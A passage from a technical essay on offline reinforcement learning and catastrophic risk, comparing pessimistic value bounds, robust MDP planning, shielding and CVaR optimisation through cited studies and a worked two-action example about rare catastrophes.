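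If the networks in the ensemble do disagree somewhat, a larger κ can help, but the policy then also avoids harmless actions on which they disagree. Choosing a richer class of functions addresses the cause more directly but requires more data. In Jiang and Xie's bound, the permitted loss grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, so even a much larger class need not require much more data. It is harder to know whether the class contains a function with the sudden drop.

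### Was pessimism meant to prevent this?

A defender of pessimism can reply that nobody designed it for tail risk, the risk of rare and very bad outcomes, and the literature largely supports this. Jin and colleagues introduce their algorithm to address insufficient coverage of the dataset, as do Li and colleagues. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods generally use conservatism specifically to keep the agent away from states and actions outside the training data, where learned models may fail. They instead use it to plan for chance events in traffic.

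Researchers who work on risk also describe this gap. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier offline work optimized average performance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that traditional approaches focus on epistemic uncertainty and often overlook randomness in the environment. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that methods built to maximize expected return cannot quantify the risk of the policy they learn. Their own system uses the conservative Q-learning penalty to avoid overestimating unfamiliar actions. It also uses a separate measure of the worst outcomes to account for randomness, which would be unnecessary if the penalty already did so.

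*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) reports an experiment in which pessimism did not visibly improve the worst runs. In one simulated task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. RAMBO, which trains on deliberately pessimistic simulated transitions, had a normalized average score of 99.6, but only 28.7 on the worst tenth of its runs. A standard model-based learner, with neither pessimism nor risk aversion, scored 99.7 on average and 31.4 on the worst tenth. TD3+BC, which imitates the actions in the dataset, scored 100.4 and 27.0. The experimenters had tuned RAMBO and TD3+BC for the worst tenth, so tuning for the average does not explain their low scores there. The paper's proposed risk-averse method scored 64.0 on the worst tenth, but its average was only 78.8.

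On a simulated HIV treatment task, by contrast, RAMBO scored 52.5 on the worst tenth of runs, almost the same as the risk-averse method's 53.9. Pessimism about expected return can therefore accompany good results in the tail on some tasks. Neither task tests for rare catastrophes, since a tenth of all runs is a hundred times as common as the one-in-a-thousand event in the two-action example.

The reply is fair to the theorems, which give no guarantees about rare events, but it is less helpful for understanding the language used around them. For example, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that one of its constraints prevents "catastrophic actions". Its lower confidence bound is the average of two value networks' estimates minus a multiple of their disagreement, and the aim is to stop estimation errors from accumulating in training. A "catastrophic"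 action in this sense is one whose value the networks have badly misestimated, whether or not it could cause irreversible harm.

A lower confidence bound can also be placed on a measure of risk instead of the expected reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) does this and proves that the loss still shrinks as 1/√n. Rare outcomes still take a lot of data to learn about, because the constant in the bound on the loss grows as the measure covers a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes. If the measure is the average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the constant is 1,000 times as large as for the ordinary average.

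## When does pessimism produce safe behavior that nobody asked for?

A pessimistic learner gives low values to whatever its data do not cover, so it tends to stay within the data, as Jiang and Xie note. If the people who collected the data avoided accidents, the learner may avoid them too, even if its reward does not penalize them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this effect goes by training agents on useless or misleading rewards.

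### Training on the wrong rewards

One of Li and colleagues' test cases is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from the D4RL benchmark that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. At each step, the true reward is one point for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A run ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues replaced this reward with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative, which penalizes staying upright and moving forward.

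The study compared five algorithms and involved about 16,000 training runs. ATAC and PSPI evaluate a policy using a second network, the critic, which assigns the policy low values while still fitting the data. The other three were conservative Q-learning; IQL, which has no explicit pessimism; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return instead of maximizing return.

The table gives the average number of steps ATAC's hopper stayed upright, over ten training runs with 50 test episodes each. The "medium" data came from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" data from a mixture of policies.

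| Dataset | Policy behind the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Medium | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Medium-replay | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Medium-expert | 622 | 930 | 885 | 965 | 837 | 998 |
| Expert | 973 | 999 | 1,000 | 997 | 995 | 999 |

In the first row, the hopper fell after 22 steps on average under random actions, but a policy trained on those records with the negated reward kept it upright for 959 steps. The wrong reward explains only part of this gain. Before substituting the rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper fell. With the true reward, this deletion alone raised the average from 79 steps to 567. The results for zero and random rewards vary so much between training runs that they don't clearly differ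 from 567.

A policy can also keep the hopper upright without doing the task. On the medium data, ATAC with zero rewards did both, scoring 94 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. It scored 85 with the true reward, and plain imitation of the data scored 53. On the medium-replay data, PSPI with the negated reward kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31, compared with 101 for the true reward. The negated reward penalizes forward movement, so one would expect a policy that stays up but hardly advances.

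The effect largely disappears when the data do not favour good behaviour. The half-cheetah, another D4RL robot, never ends a run early, so good and bad runs are equally long. On its medium-expert data, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward and 41 to 46 with wrong rewards, while imitation scored 68.

The choice of algorithm matters too. When conservative Q-learning was trained on expert hopper data with zero rewards, the hopper fell after 19 steps on average, whereas the expert had kept it upright for 973. The algorithm did no better with the true reward when the falls were removed from the data, so removing them was enough to cause the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without end-of-run signals.

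For each dataset and reward, the experimenters chose the strength of pessimism by running policies in the simulator and scoring them with the true reward. The results therefore show that some setting works, but a user without the true reward would need another way to find it. Even settings tuned this way sometimes did worse in the final runs. On the medium-expert data with random rewards, PSPI's hopper stayed up for 925 steps during tuning but only 546 afterward.

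Li and colleagues found a similar effect on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 10 runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with noise added. When inserting a peg, imitation succeeded in 58% of tests, ATAC with the true reward in 82%, and ATAC with the wrong rewards in 83% to 92%. But when picking objects from a bin, ATAC succeeded in only 41% of tests even with the true reward, against 72% for imitation.

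These datasets favoured success partly because Li and colleagues changed the environment. They ended each run when the arm succeeded and marked the success as permanent, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. In the original version every run lasts 500 steps, and they note that data from runs of equal length generally have no helpful bias.

Li and colleagues report that Shin, Dragan and Brown had also found that offline methods can learn well from zero or random rewards on D4RL's locomotion data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) screens its datasets with the same three wrong rewards, because data that yield good policies without a correct reward can't test a method for learning rewards. For the same reason, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets on which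 random and constant rewards fail. Whether an agent learns well from wrong rewards therefore depends on the dataset as well as the algorithm.

### Why runs that break off look bad

Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a grid of 25 squares. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key, which gives a reward of 1. Touching lava gives −1, and every other move gives −0.01. The data contain 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route into the lava. The runs into the lava end on contact, but the agent can stay at the key until its steps run out.

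Imitation copies the most common route, enters the lava and ends with a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets a return of 0.92, the highest possible, whether the rewards it learns from are true, zero, random or negated.

With zero rewards, the data don't include what happens after the agent touches the lava, so the algorithm assigns that state a floor value below any possible return, in this case −1 or lower. The data do include the agent staying at the key until the last step, which has a value of 0. The algorithm carries these values backwards along the two routes and therefore chooses the key. (The grid is deterministic, so the usual penalty for thin data is unnecessary.) With negated rewards, touching the lava earns a reward of 1, but the floor is now −2 or lower, so the lava route is still slightly worse than the route to the key.

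The effect depends on the low floor. The version by Jin and colleagues raises negative values to 0. With zero rewards, every action would then have the same value, and the algorithm would not prefer the key. To produce the effect, the learner must assign the unknown a lower value than anything in the data, which is more pessimistic than a lower bound on the return needs to be.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this effect deliberately. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and the paper's method speeds it up by keeping the learner near the demonstrator's data. In the paper's example, an action that never appears in the data gets the value −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

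### What the theorem bounds

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem that nobody gave it, which is to maximize the return under the rewards in the data, right or wrong, while never leaving the data's support. The support is the set of states and actions that the data-collecting process can produce. Formally, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a cost of 1 for each step outside the support and a limit of zero on the expected cost.

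The proof relies on the fact that such an algorithm does nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the data and stays above a fixed lower limit elsewhere. The more pessimistic the algorithm, the lower this limit. If the limit is low enough, one of these reward functions heavily penalizes leaving the support. A policy that often left would do badly under that function, so the learned policy can leave only rarely. Li and colleagues establish the required property for several algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL, but not for conservative Q-learning.

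For the policy to also perform well under the true reward, the data must have a *positive bias*: for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is also close to the best policy under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the support. Data from a poor policy can also have this property if someone stops each run before it goes badly wrong.

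The safety part of the theorem does not depend on positive bias. It states that, with high probability over datasets,

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards, and ι shrinks as the pessimism and the amount of data increase.

Discounting makes this a weak limit on late departures. If a policy is certain to leave the support at step T, the left side equals γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, that is 0.0066, so a bound of 1% permits a policy that always leaves the support at step 500. It also permits a constant risk of leaving of about 1 in 10,000 per step, which adds up to roughly 10% over 1,000 steps.

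### When staying within the data is safe

Leaving the support of the data and causing harm are different events, which Li and colleagues connect with a corollary. If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data, then the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, in the sense of the bound above.

This condition is most plausible when qualified operators collect the data and someone intervenes before an accident. Suppose a safety driver takes over from a test car whenever a collision looks likely, and the recording stops there. A sufficiently pessimistic learner treats the takeover as a dead end and avoids the situations that lead to it, even though the data contain no crash and nobody has labelled anything as dangerous. A learner that imitated the data could instead copy the manoeuvres that made the takeovers necessary. Li and colleagues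 mention that learning from such data could avoid the need to harm patients, for example, to obtain examples of harm.

They tested the corollary on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC met the benchmark's cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialized method for each dataset, which was given both the full data and the limit, met it on seven.

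That is a good result for algorithms with no safety component, but the limit allows a total cost of about 34 per run. ATAC's average cost ranged from about 17 on its safest dataset to over 200 on its worst. Even with every recorded violation deleted from the data, the learned policies still committed violations. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and acknowledge that their theory leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

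*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to safe transitions by making the recorded actions as likely as possible, but the fitted policy may still give some probability to states outside the safe data. The paper therefore claims no strict guarantee that running this policy is safe, and uses it only as a constraint when training another policy.

### When the data contain or conceal the harm

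If harmful actions are common in the data, the constraint does not exclude them, because they lie within the support. A correct reward can still steer the learner away from them if the data also cover a better alternative. If every clinician in a set of records overused the same sedative, pessimism would favour continuing to overuse it. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against what the user intends, even a correct reward will not produce the intended behaviour. They add that relabelling the rewards cannot easily correct social biases in the data.

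The support constraint permits any action that can occur in the data, however rarely, so it permits the rare mistakes of good operators. The penalty for thin data may still discourage them. Li and colleagues note that an expert who occasionally takes very bad actions can be a good model for imitation, yet produce data without positive bias.

A familiar action may also fail only by chance. In the version of the two-action example where a catastrophe gives a reward of 0, B averages 0.999 and A averages 0.9. Suppose the learner has unlimited records of both actions, an ordinary use ends in a known state with value 0, and the learner assigns a value of −200 to any state with no further records. (−200 is the lowest value Li and colleagues allowed in their D4RL runs of ATAC and PSPI with zero or random rewards.) The learner's choice then depends on how the data record a catastrophe.

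| Record of a catastrophe | Learner's value for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a known final state worth 0 | 0.999 | B |
| Breaks off in a state with no further records | 0.799 | A |
| Missing from the data | 1.000 | B |

In the first row, the data's support includes the catastrophe, so the learner can stay within the data by causing it. Li and colleagues deleted the hopper's falls because an agent could otherwise satisfy the constraint by falling.

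But deleting records of harm makes an action look safer when the harm depends on chance. If an action always causes a fall, deleting the falls removes that action from the data, and a pessimistic learner avoids it. If the action causes harm once in a thousand uses, deletion removes only the harmful outcome and leaves 999 apparent successes. The theorem does not cover such data, because it assumes that the recorded next states occur with their true probabilities.

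The second row is the favourable case, but the protection comes from the size of the floor value, which acts as a penalty of 200 for a catastrophe. The learner still chooses B if B's chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 10,000, B's value is 0.98, and using B 10,000 times would carry a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

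## Does planning for the worst-case model prevent catastrophes?

The learners discussed so far lower their value estimates wherever their data provide poor coverage. A robust planner instead keeps a set of environment models that fit the data and evaluates each policy by its expected return under the model that is worst for that policy. The standard theory comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

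### The worst model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A robust MDP replaces this one table of probabilities with a set of tables, the uncertainty set 𝒫. The objective is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π if P is the true model. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The planner chooses a policy, and then an imagined adversary, often called nature, chooses the model in 𝒫 that makes the policy's return lowest.

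The set usually comes from data. An earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann et al., 2013) builds a confidence region that contains the true model with a chosen probability, 1 − β. If the true model is in the set, the policy's true expected return cannot be lower than its expected return under the worst model in the set. So with probability at least 1 − β, this worst-case return is a lower bound on J. A robust planner is thus a pessimistic learner that obtains its bound L(π) by searching through models instead of subtracting a penalty. Its guarantee is also about expected return.

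### Why nature chooses separately in each state

Robust planners usually work backwards through the states, like pessimistic value iteration. The robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case value of a state s as

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state s′ after action a. Iyengar proves that this recursion gives the right answer if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices elsewhere or later.

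Real uncertainties are often linked. A steady wind of unknown direction that slows a drone on its way out will speed it up on its way back. A rectangular set leaves out this link, so its worst case can have a headwind in both directions.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. It can be read as an illness that recurs every second step and has two possible drugs, one of which always works while the other never does. A successful treatment earns one point, and the discount factor here is 0.9 per step. A doctor who knew the right drug would get a return of 4.74. The others depend on what nature may do:

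| Nature's freedom | Best worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Decides once which drug works | 4.29 |
| Decides again at each recurrence | 2.37 |
| Decides separately for each drug at each recurrence | 0 |

In the first row, the doctor picks a drug at random and switches if it fails. In the second, past results don't help, so the doctor can only keep choosing at random. The robust Bellman equation describes the third row, where nature can make whichever drug the doctor picks fail, even though every model the doctor started with contained a drug that works.

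Planners accept this distortion because the alternative is hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer, on statistical grounds, a model that stays fixed over time, but they solve the version in which nature can keep changing it. With their sets, this takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning. Ou and Bi's 2024 review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describes rectangular sets as tractable but conservative.

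A rectangular set can only lower the worst-case return, so the lower bound remains valid. But the extra caution applies to anything that lowers the return, including headwinds and wasted treatments, not just to catastrophes.

### Each model still averages over outcomes

The objective takes the minimum over models, but within each model J is still an average over good and bad runs. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, concludes that the robust objective is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter considers this natural when a policy runs many times, because good and bad luck then average out. That justification doesn't extend to catastrophes, because no number of good runs can compensate for a catastrophic one.

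In the two-action example with a catastrophe payoff of 0, suppose the planner knows that A pays 0.9 and treats every failure probability for B between 0 and q as possible. B's worst-case expected payoff is then 1 − q, so the planner chooses B unless q exceeds 10%, a hundred times the true failure rate. With q = 5%, it chooses B even though its worst-case model predicts a catastrophe once in every 20 uses on average.

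A little data can bring q below 10%. If n records of B contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below 10% at n = 29. The first 29 uses of B have a 97% chance of including no catastrophe. The LCB rule with the Hoeffding penalty needed 119 such records before it chose B, so the tighter bound on the failure probability makes the planner choose the dangerous action sooner here.

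RAMBO is also a robust planner, which Rigter presents as a way to solve a robust MDP built from offline data. In the currency task, it did well on average but poorly on the worst tenth of its runs, as one would expect from a method that guards against a wrong model but not against an unfavourable exchange rate.

### Which failures the set includes

A planner can guard against a failure only if some model in its set gives that failure a positive probability. Most uncertainty sets contain all distributions p within some distance of the observed frequencies f, and the choice of distance determines how much probability p can give to outcomes that never occurred in the data. The table shows the highest failure probability that each type of set allows for B after 500 records without a catastrophe.

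| Type of set | Condition on p | Highest failure probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | Σ p log(p/f) ≤ c | 0 for every c |
| Likelihood | Σ f log(f/p) ≤ c | 1 − e^(−c), or 0.6% for c = 0.006 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − f\| ≤ ρ | ρ |
| Wasserstein | average distance moved ≤ w | w/d, where d is the distance to the failure state |

The first two rows both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. In the relative entropy set, an outcome with f = 0 makes the sum infinite unless p is also 0, so every model in the set gives zero probability to outcomes that have not yet been observed. In the likelihood set, such an outcome adds nothing to the sum, so p can be positive. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe both sets, and for the relative entropy set they require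 a reference distribution that is positive for every outcome. Raw frequencies do not meet this requirement when a possible outcome is missing from the data.

The total variation set lets nature move a share ρ of the probability to any state. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) use this set in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, and their formula for the worst case includes the lowest value of any state, whether or not the data include a transition to it. Finding that value is impractical in large problems, so they assume that the environment has a "fail-state" with zero reward.

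The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn f into p. The probability of failure that such a set allows therefore depends on how far apart the designer places the states. If the designer places a crash far from normal driving, the same w limits a crash to a lower probability.

But including the catastrophe in the set doesn't help the planner avoid it if the set allows it the same probability under every action. Suppose the data contain 500 records of each action, none with a catastrophe, and the planner uses a total variation set of size ρ for both. The worst-case payoff is 0.9(1 − ρ) for A and 1 − ρ for B, so the planner chooses B at any ρ below 1. A catastrophe payoff of −1,000 doesn't change this, because B's worst case is still better by 0.1(1 − ρ). For the planner to choose A, the set must allow the catastrophe a lower probability under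 A, which needs a justification such as more records of A or knowledge of how the environment works.

### Must the data contain the failures?

Cohen and Hutter object that the robust methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assume approximately correct transition probabilities for the whole environment. They argue that someone must first explore the environment to get these probabilities, and must observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

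The objection applies to the theorem of Panaganti and colleagues, even though their algorithm learns entirely offline. They assume that the dataset covers the states and actions that any policy would visit in the environment that produced the data. If some policy would drive a car off a bridge, the dataset has to include cars going off the bridge.

*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) weakens this coverage requirement. Its algorithm plans for the worst model in a set defined by KL divergence, and also subtracts a penalty from its value estimates where data are thin. The data need to cover only the best robust policy, including the states it could reach if the environment changed within the allowed range. They can therefore omit failures that only other policies would cause.

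Failures that the best robust policy might cause are harder to deal with. The amount of data that Shi and Chi's guarantee requires is proportional to 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that this policy encounters. Other things equal, the guarantee requires 100 times as much data for a policy whose rarest transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000 as for one whose rarest transition has a probability of 1 in 10. Shi and Chi prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor for some sizes of the uncertainty set. Their guarantee also applies only to worst-case expected return.

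Making the set wider where there are fewer observations, as Grand-Clément suggests, answers part of the objection more simply. For an action with no records, the set could contain every distribution over next states, and the planner would then value the action as if it led to the worst state. The planner could avoid a cliff without any record of a fall, provided the designer had included the bottom of the cliff as a state.

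None of the sets in the table can assign probability to a state that is missing from the model, so they don't cover failures that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter raise this problem for advanced agents, which may face new kinds of failure, so their agent considers a much broader class of world-models.

### The worst outcome

A planner could instead judge each action by its worst single possible outcome, however unlikely. Cohen and Hutter attribute this approach to Heger, who proposed it in 1994 for known environments. It replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with a minimum over all next states with positive probability. A robust planner would compute the same thing if its set contained every distribution over those states, because the worst distribution would put all the probability on the worst state.

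Under this rule, B is worth 0 and A is worth 0.9, so the planner chooses A, even if B's chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. But if A also had a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe worth 0, both actions would be worth 0 and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. Almost every medical treatment and car journey carries some risk of death, so the planner would often rate careful and reckless options as equally bad. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good.

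Gaskett instead assumed that at each future step the agent has some chance of taking the worst available action rather than the best. A route along the edge of a cliff then gets a low value because one wrong step would be fatal, while a route through open ground loses little value. The designer chooses this probability, which need not match the real probability of an accident.

If the environment is unknown, the worst-outcome rule also depends on the catastrophe having appeared in the data. If 500 records of B contain no catastrophe, the worst payoff in those records is 1, and the rule picks B.

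### The worst-case probability of failure

Researchers in formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a specification, keep the uncertainty set but replace the expected return with a probability. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) estimate an interval for each transition probability from a dataset, then compute the highest probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state, assuming the worst values within the intervals. The recursion is the robust Bellman equation with values fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for unsafe states, and with no other rewards or discounting.

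The result is a lower bound on the best achievable probability of staying safe that holds with a chosen confidence over datasets. Unlike a bound on return, it does not depend on how many points are deducted for a catastrophe. The method uses the bound to block actions whose worst-case risk is above a threshold, a technique called shielding.

The calculation requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, though not how likely those transitions are. In the two-action example, knowing the possible transitions is enough to show that A is safe without any records. It also keeps B's failure in the model even if that failure has never happened.

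However, the intervals are wide. At the 90% confidence level in Galesloot and colleagues' experiments, the interval after 500 records of B without a catastrophe still includes failure probabilities up to about 6%. Lowering that limit below 1% would take around 20,500 such records. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

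The experiments covered four small simulated tasks. On Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, the methods with the safety check almost never produced a policy with a negative expected return, which in these tasks would mean that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. The risk threshold was 20% in three of the tasks and 1% in the fourth, far from what a rare catastrophe would require. The paper also reports better worst-case performance, measured as the average over the ten worst of 1,000 repetitions. Each repetition used a new dataset and was scored by the policy's expected return, so this measure reflects unlucky datasets more than unlucky outcomes when the policy is used.

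The threshold also doesn't limit the total risk of a run. It applies separately in each state, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. With a threshold slightly above 1%, a policy could take a permitted 1% risk at each of 100 steps and have a 63% chance of reaching an unsafe state.

### When worst-case return is a usable proxy

The limit on the catastrophe probability p derived earlier for the LCB rule also applies here if the true model is in the set. With z, the worst-case return of the chosen policy, in place of V* − ε, it becomes

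p ≤ (G − z)/D

When a catastrophe in the example gives a return of 0, the highest return without a catastrophe (G) and the smallest loss from a catastrophe (D) are both 1. The planner can always get z = 0.9 by choosing A, so it guarantees only that the risk of catastrophe is at most 10%. This is why it kept choosing B until q passed 10%. If a catastrophe gives a return of −1,000, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, as before.

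That limit is low enough to exclude B, provided the set includes models in which B can cause the catastrophe and none in which A can. After 500 records of B without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6%, so B's worst-case payoff is about −5 and the planner chooses A. The LCB rule chose B after 500 such records of each action. The robust planner would switch to B only after about 30,000 records of B without a catastrophe, and at B's true failure rate the chance of getting them is below one in a trillion.

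This protection disappears if either condition on the set fails. If the planner uses a relative entropy set around the observed frequencies, the set excludes the catastrophe and B's worst-case payoff is 1. If the planner does not know that A is safe and has 500 clean records of each action, the worst-case payoffs are about −5.08 for A and −4.98 for B. The planner chooses B in both cases.

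## Does optimizing the worst outcomes instead of the average help?

A robust planner guards against a wrong model, but under each model it still averages good runs with bad ones. Risk-averse methods replace that average with another measure, most often the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR equals the ordinary expected return when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks toward 0.

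### How small α has to be

In the two-action example, action A always pays 0.9, so its CVaR is 0.9 at every α. As long as α is at least 0.001, B's catastrophe probability, the worst fraction α of B's outcomes includes all the catastrophes, which pay 0, and the rest are payoffs of 1. This gives

CVaR_α(B) = 1 − 0.001/α

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.9 | 0.999 | B |
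| 10% | 0.9 | 0.99 | B |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.98 | B |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | tie |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0 | A |

A scores higher only when α is below 1%. If the catastrophe had a probability of one in a million, α would have to be below one in 100,000. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how rare the catastrophe is before choosing α.

A small α does strengthen the guarantee. Suppose again that a run without a catastrophe returns at most G and a run with one returns at most G − D. If a policy's CVaR is at least z, and z is above G − D, catastrophes can make up only part of the worst fraction α. Their share of it is p/α, where p is the catastrophe probability, so z ≤ G − (p/α)D, or

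p ≤ α(G − z)/D

This limit is α times the earlier one for expected return. In the example, choosing A guarantees z = 0.9, which limits the risk to α/10. With α = 5%, the limit is 0.5%, five times B's actual risk. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires an α of 1 in 10,000.

### The link to worst-case planning

CVaR can also be written as an expected return that an adversary has made worse. Rigter and colleagues state the equivalence, or duality, as

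CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here Z is the return, and ξ is the weight that the adversary assigns to each outcome. The adversary can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. With α = 5% the cap is 20, so the adversary raises B's catastrophe probability from 0.1% to 2%, and B's expected payoff becomes 0.98. With α = 1% it can raise the probability to 10%, the worst-case failure rate at which the robust planner stopped choosing B.

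A policy's CVaR is therefore a lower bound on its expected return under every model that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the original model does. Armengol Urpí and colleagues conclude that optimizing CVaR is also a form of pessimism about the mean. Unlike the limits of an uncertainty set built from data, the 1/α cap stays the same however many records the learner has, so a planner that knows B's probabilities exactly still gives bad outcomes the same extra weight.

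But multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If the learner's model contains no catastrophe, no α will put one there.

### Risk over a whole run or at each step

When a run contains many decisions, a designer can apply CVaR once to the total return (static risk) or at every step to the value of the next state (dynamic, or iterated, risk). The two methods can rank the actions differently even in the two-action example. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 uses, each for a different patient, and α = 0.5%. A earns 900. The worst 0.5% of runs of B contain 4.9 catastrophes on average but still earn about 995, so static CVaR ranks B higher. The ordinary payoffs within a run offset the catastrophes, as they do in an average. Applying CVaR to each use separately values B at 0.8 per use, or 800 in total, which ranks A higher.

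Dynamic risk can also exaggerate the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a plant fails only if two safety systems fail one after the other, each with probability 1%, so the true risk is 0.01%. With α = 5%, static CVaR treats the plant's failure as 20 times as likely, or 0.2%. Dynamic CVaR multiplies each system's failure probability by 20, which gives 20% × 20%, or 4%. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic risk can be overly conservative and that its values are hard to interpret. They use it because it discourages the policy from leaving the region covered by the data at any step, but they evaluate their policies by static CVaR.

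Static risk is harder to optimize, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, handle this with the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − Z, 0)]/α }

The number b is a target, and only shortfalls below it count against the policy. The algorithm includes the target in the state and subtracts each reward from it. The policy can then act differently in otherwise identical states depending on how much of the target remains.

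### Too few records in the tail

The usual estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst αn of n records. With 500 records and α = 0.5%, that is two and a half records. The estimate for B then depends almost entirely on how many catastrophes happened to occur:

| Catastrophes in 500 records of B | Probability | Estimated CVaR (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.2 |
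| 3 or more | 1% | 0 |

In the most likely case, the learner chooses B, as it would if it maximized the average. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, the learner would need about 3 million records for a 95% chance that at least one of them contains it.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, try to avoid this problem by extrapolating from milder losses. They set a threshold, fit a standard curve (the generalized Pareto distribution) to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and calculate the far tail from that curve. In their comparison, this improved on plain averaging for some distributions. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that if the threshold is too low, the curve may not fit the tail and the estimate is badly biased.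 A learner also has to choose a threshold repeatedly during training.

The result is also sensitive to the fitted shape parameter. Suppose 5% of runs lose more than 10 units, and the fitted scale of the excess over 10 is 4. The estimated average loss over the worst 0.1% of runs is about 30 if the shape parameter is 0, 45 if it is 0.2 and 80 if it is 0.4.

Extrapolation helps only if mild losses are informative about severe ones. For example, a river's ordinary floods may indicate how high a rare one could rise. But B's ordinary payoffs are all exactly 1, so no curve fitted to them could reveal the catastrophe.

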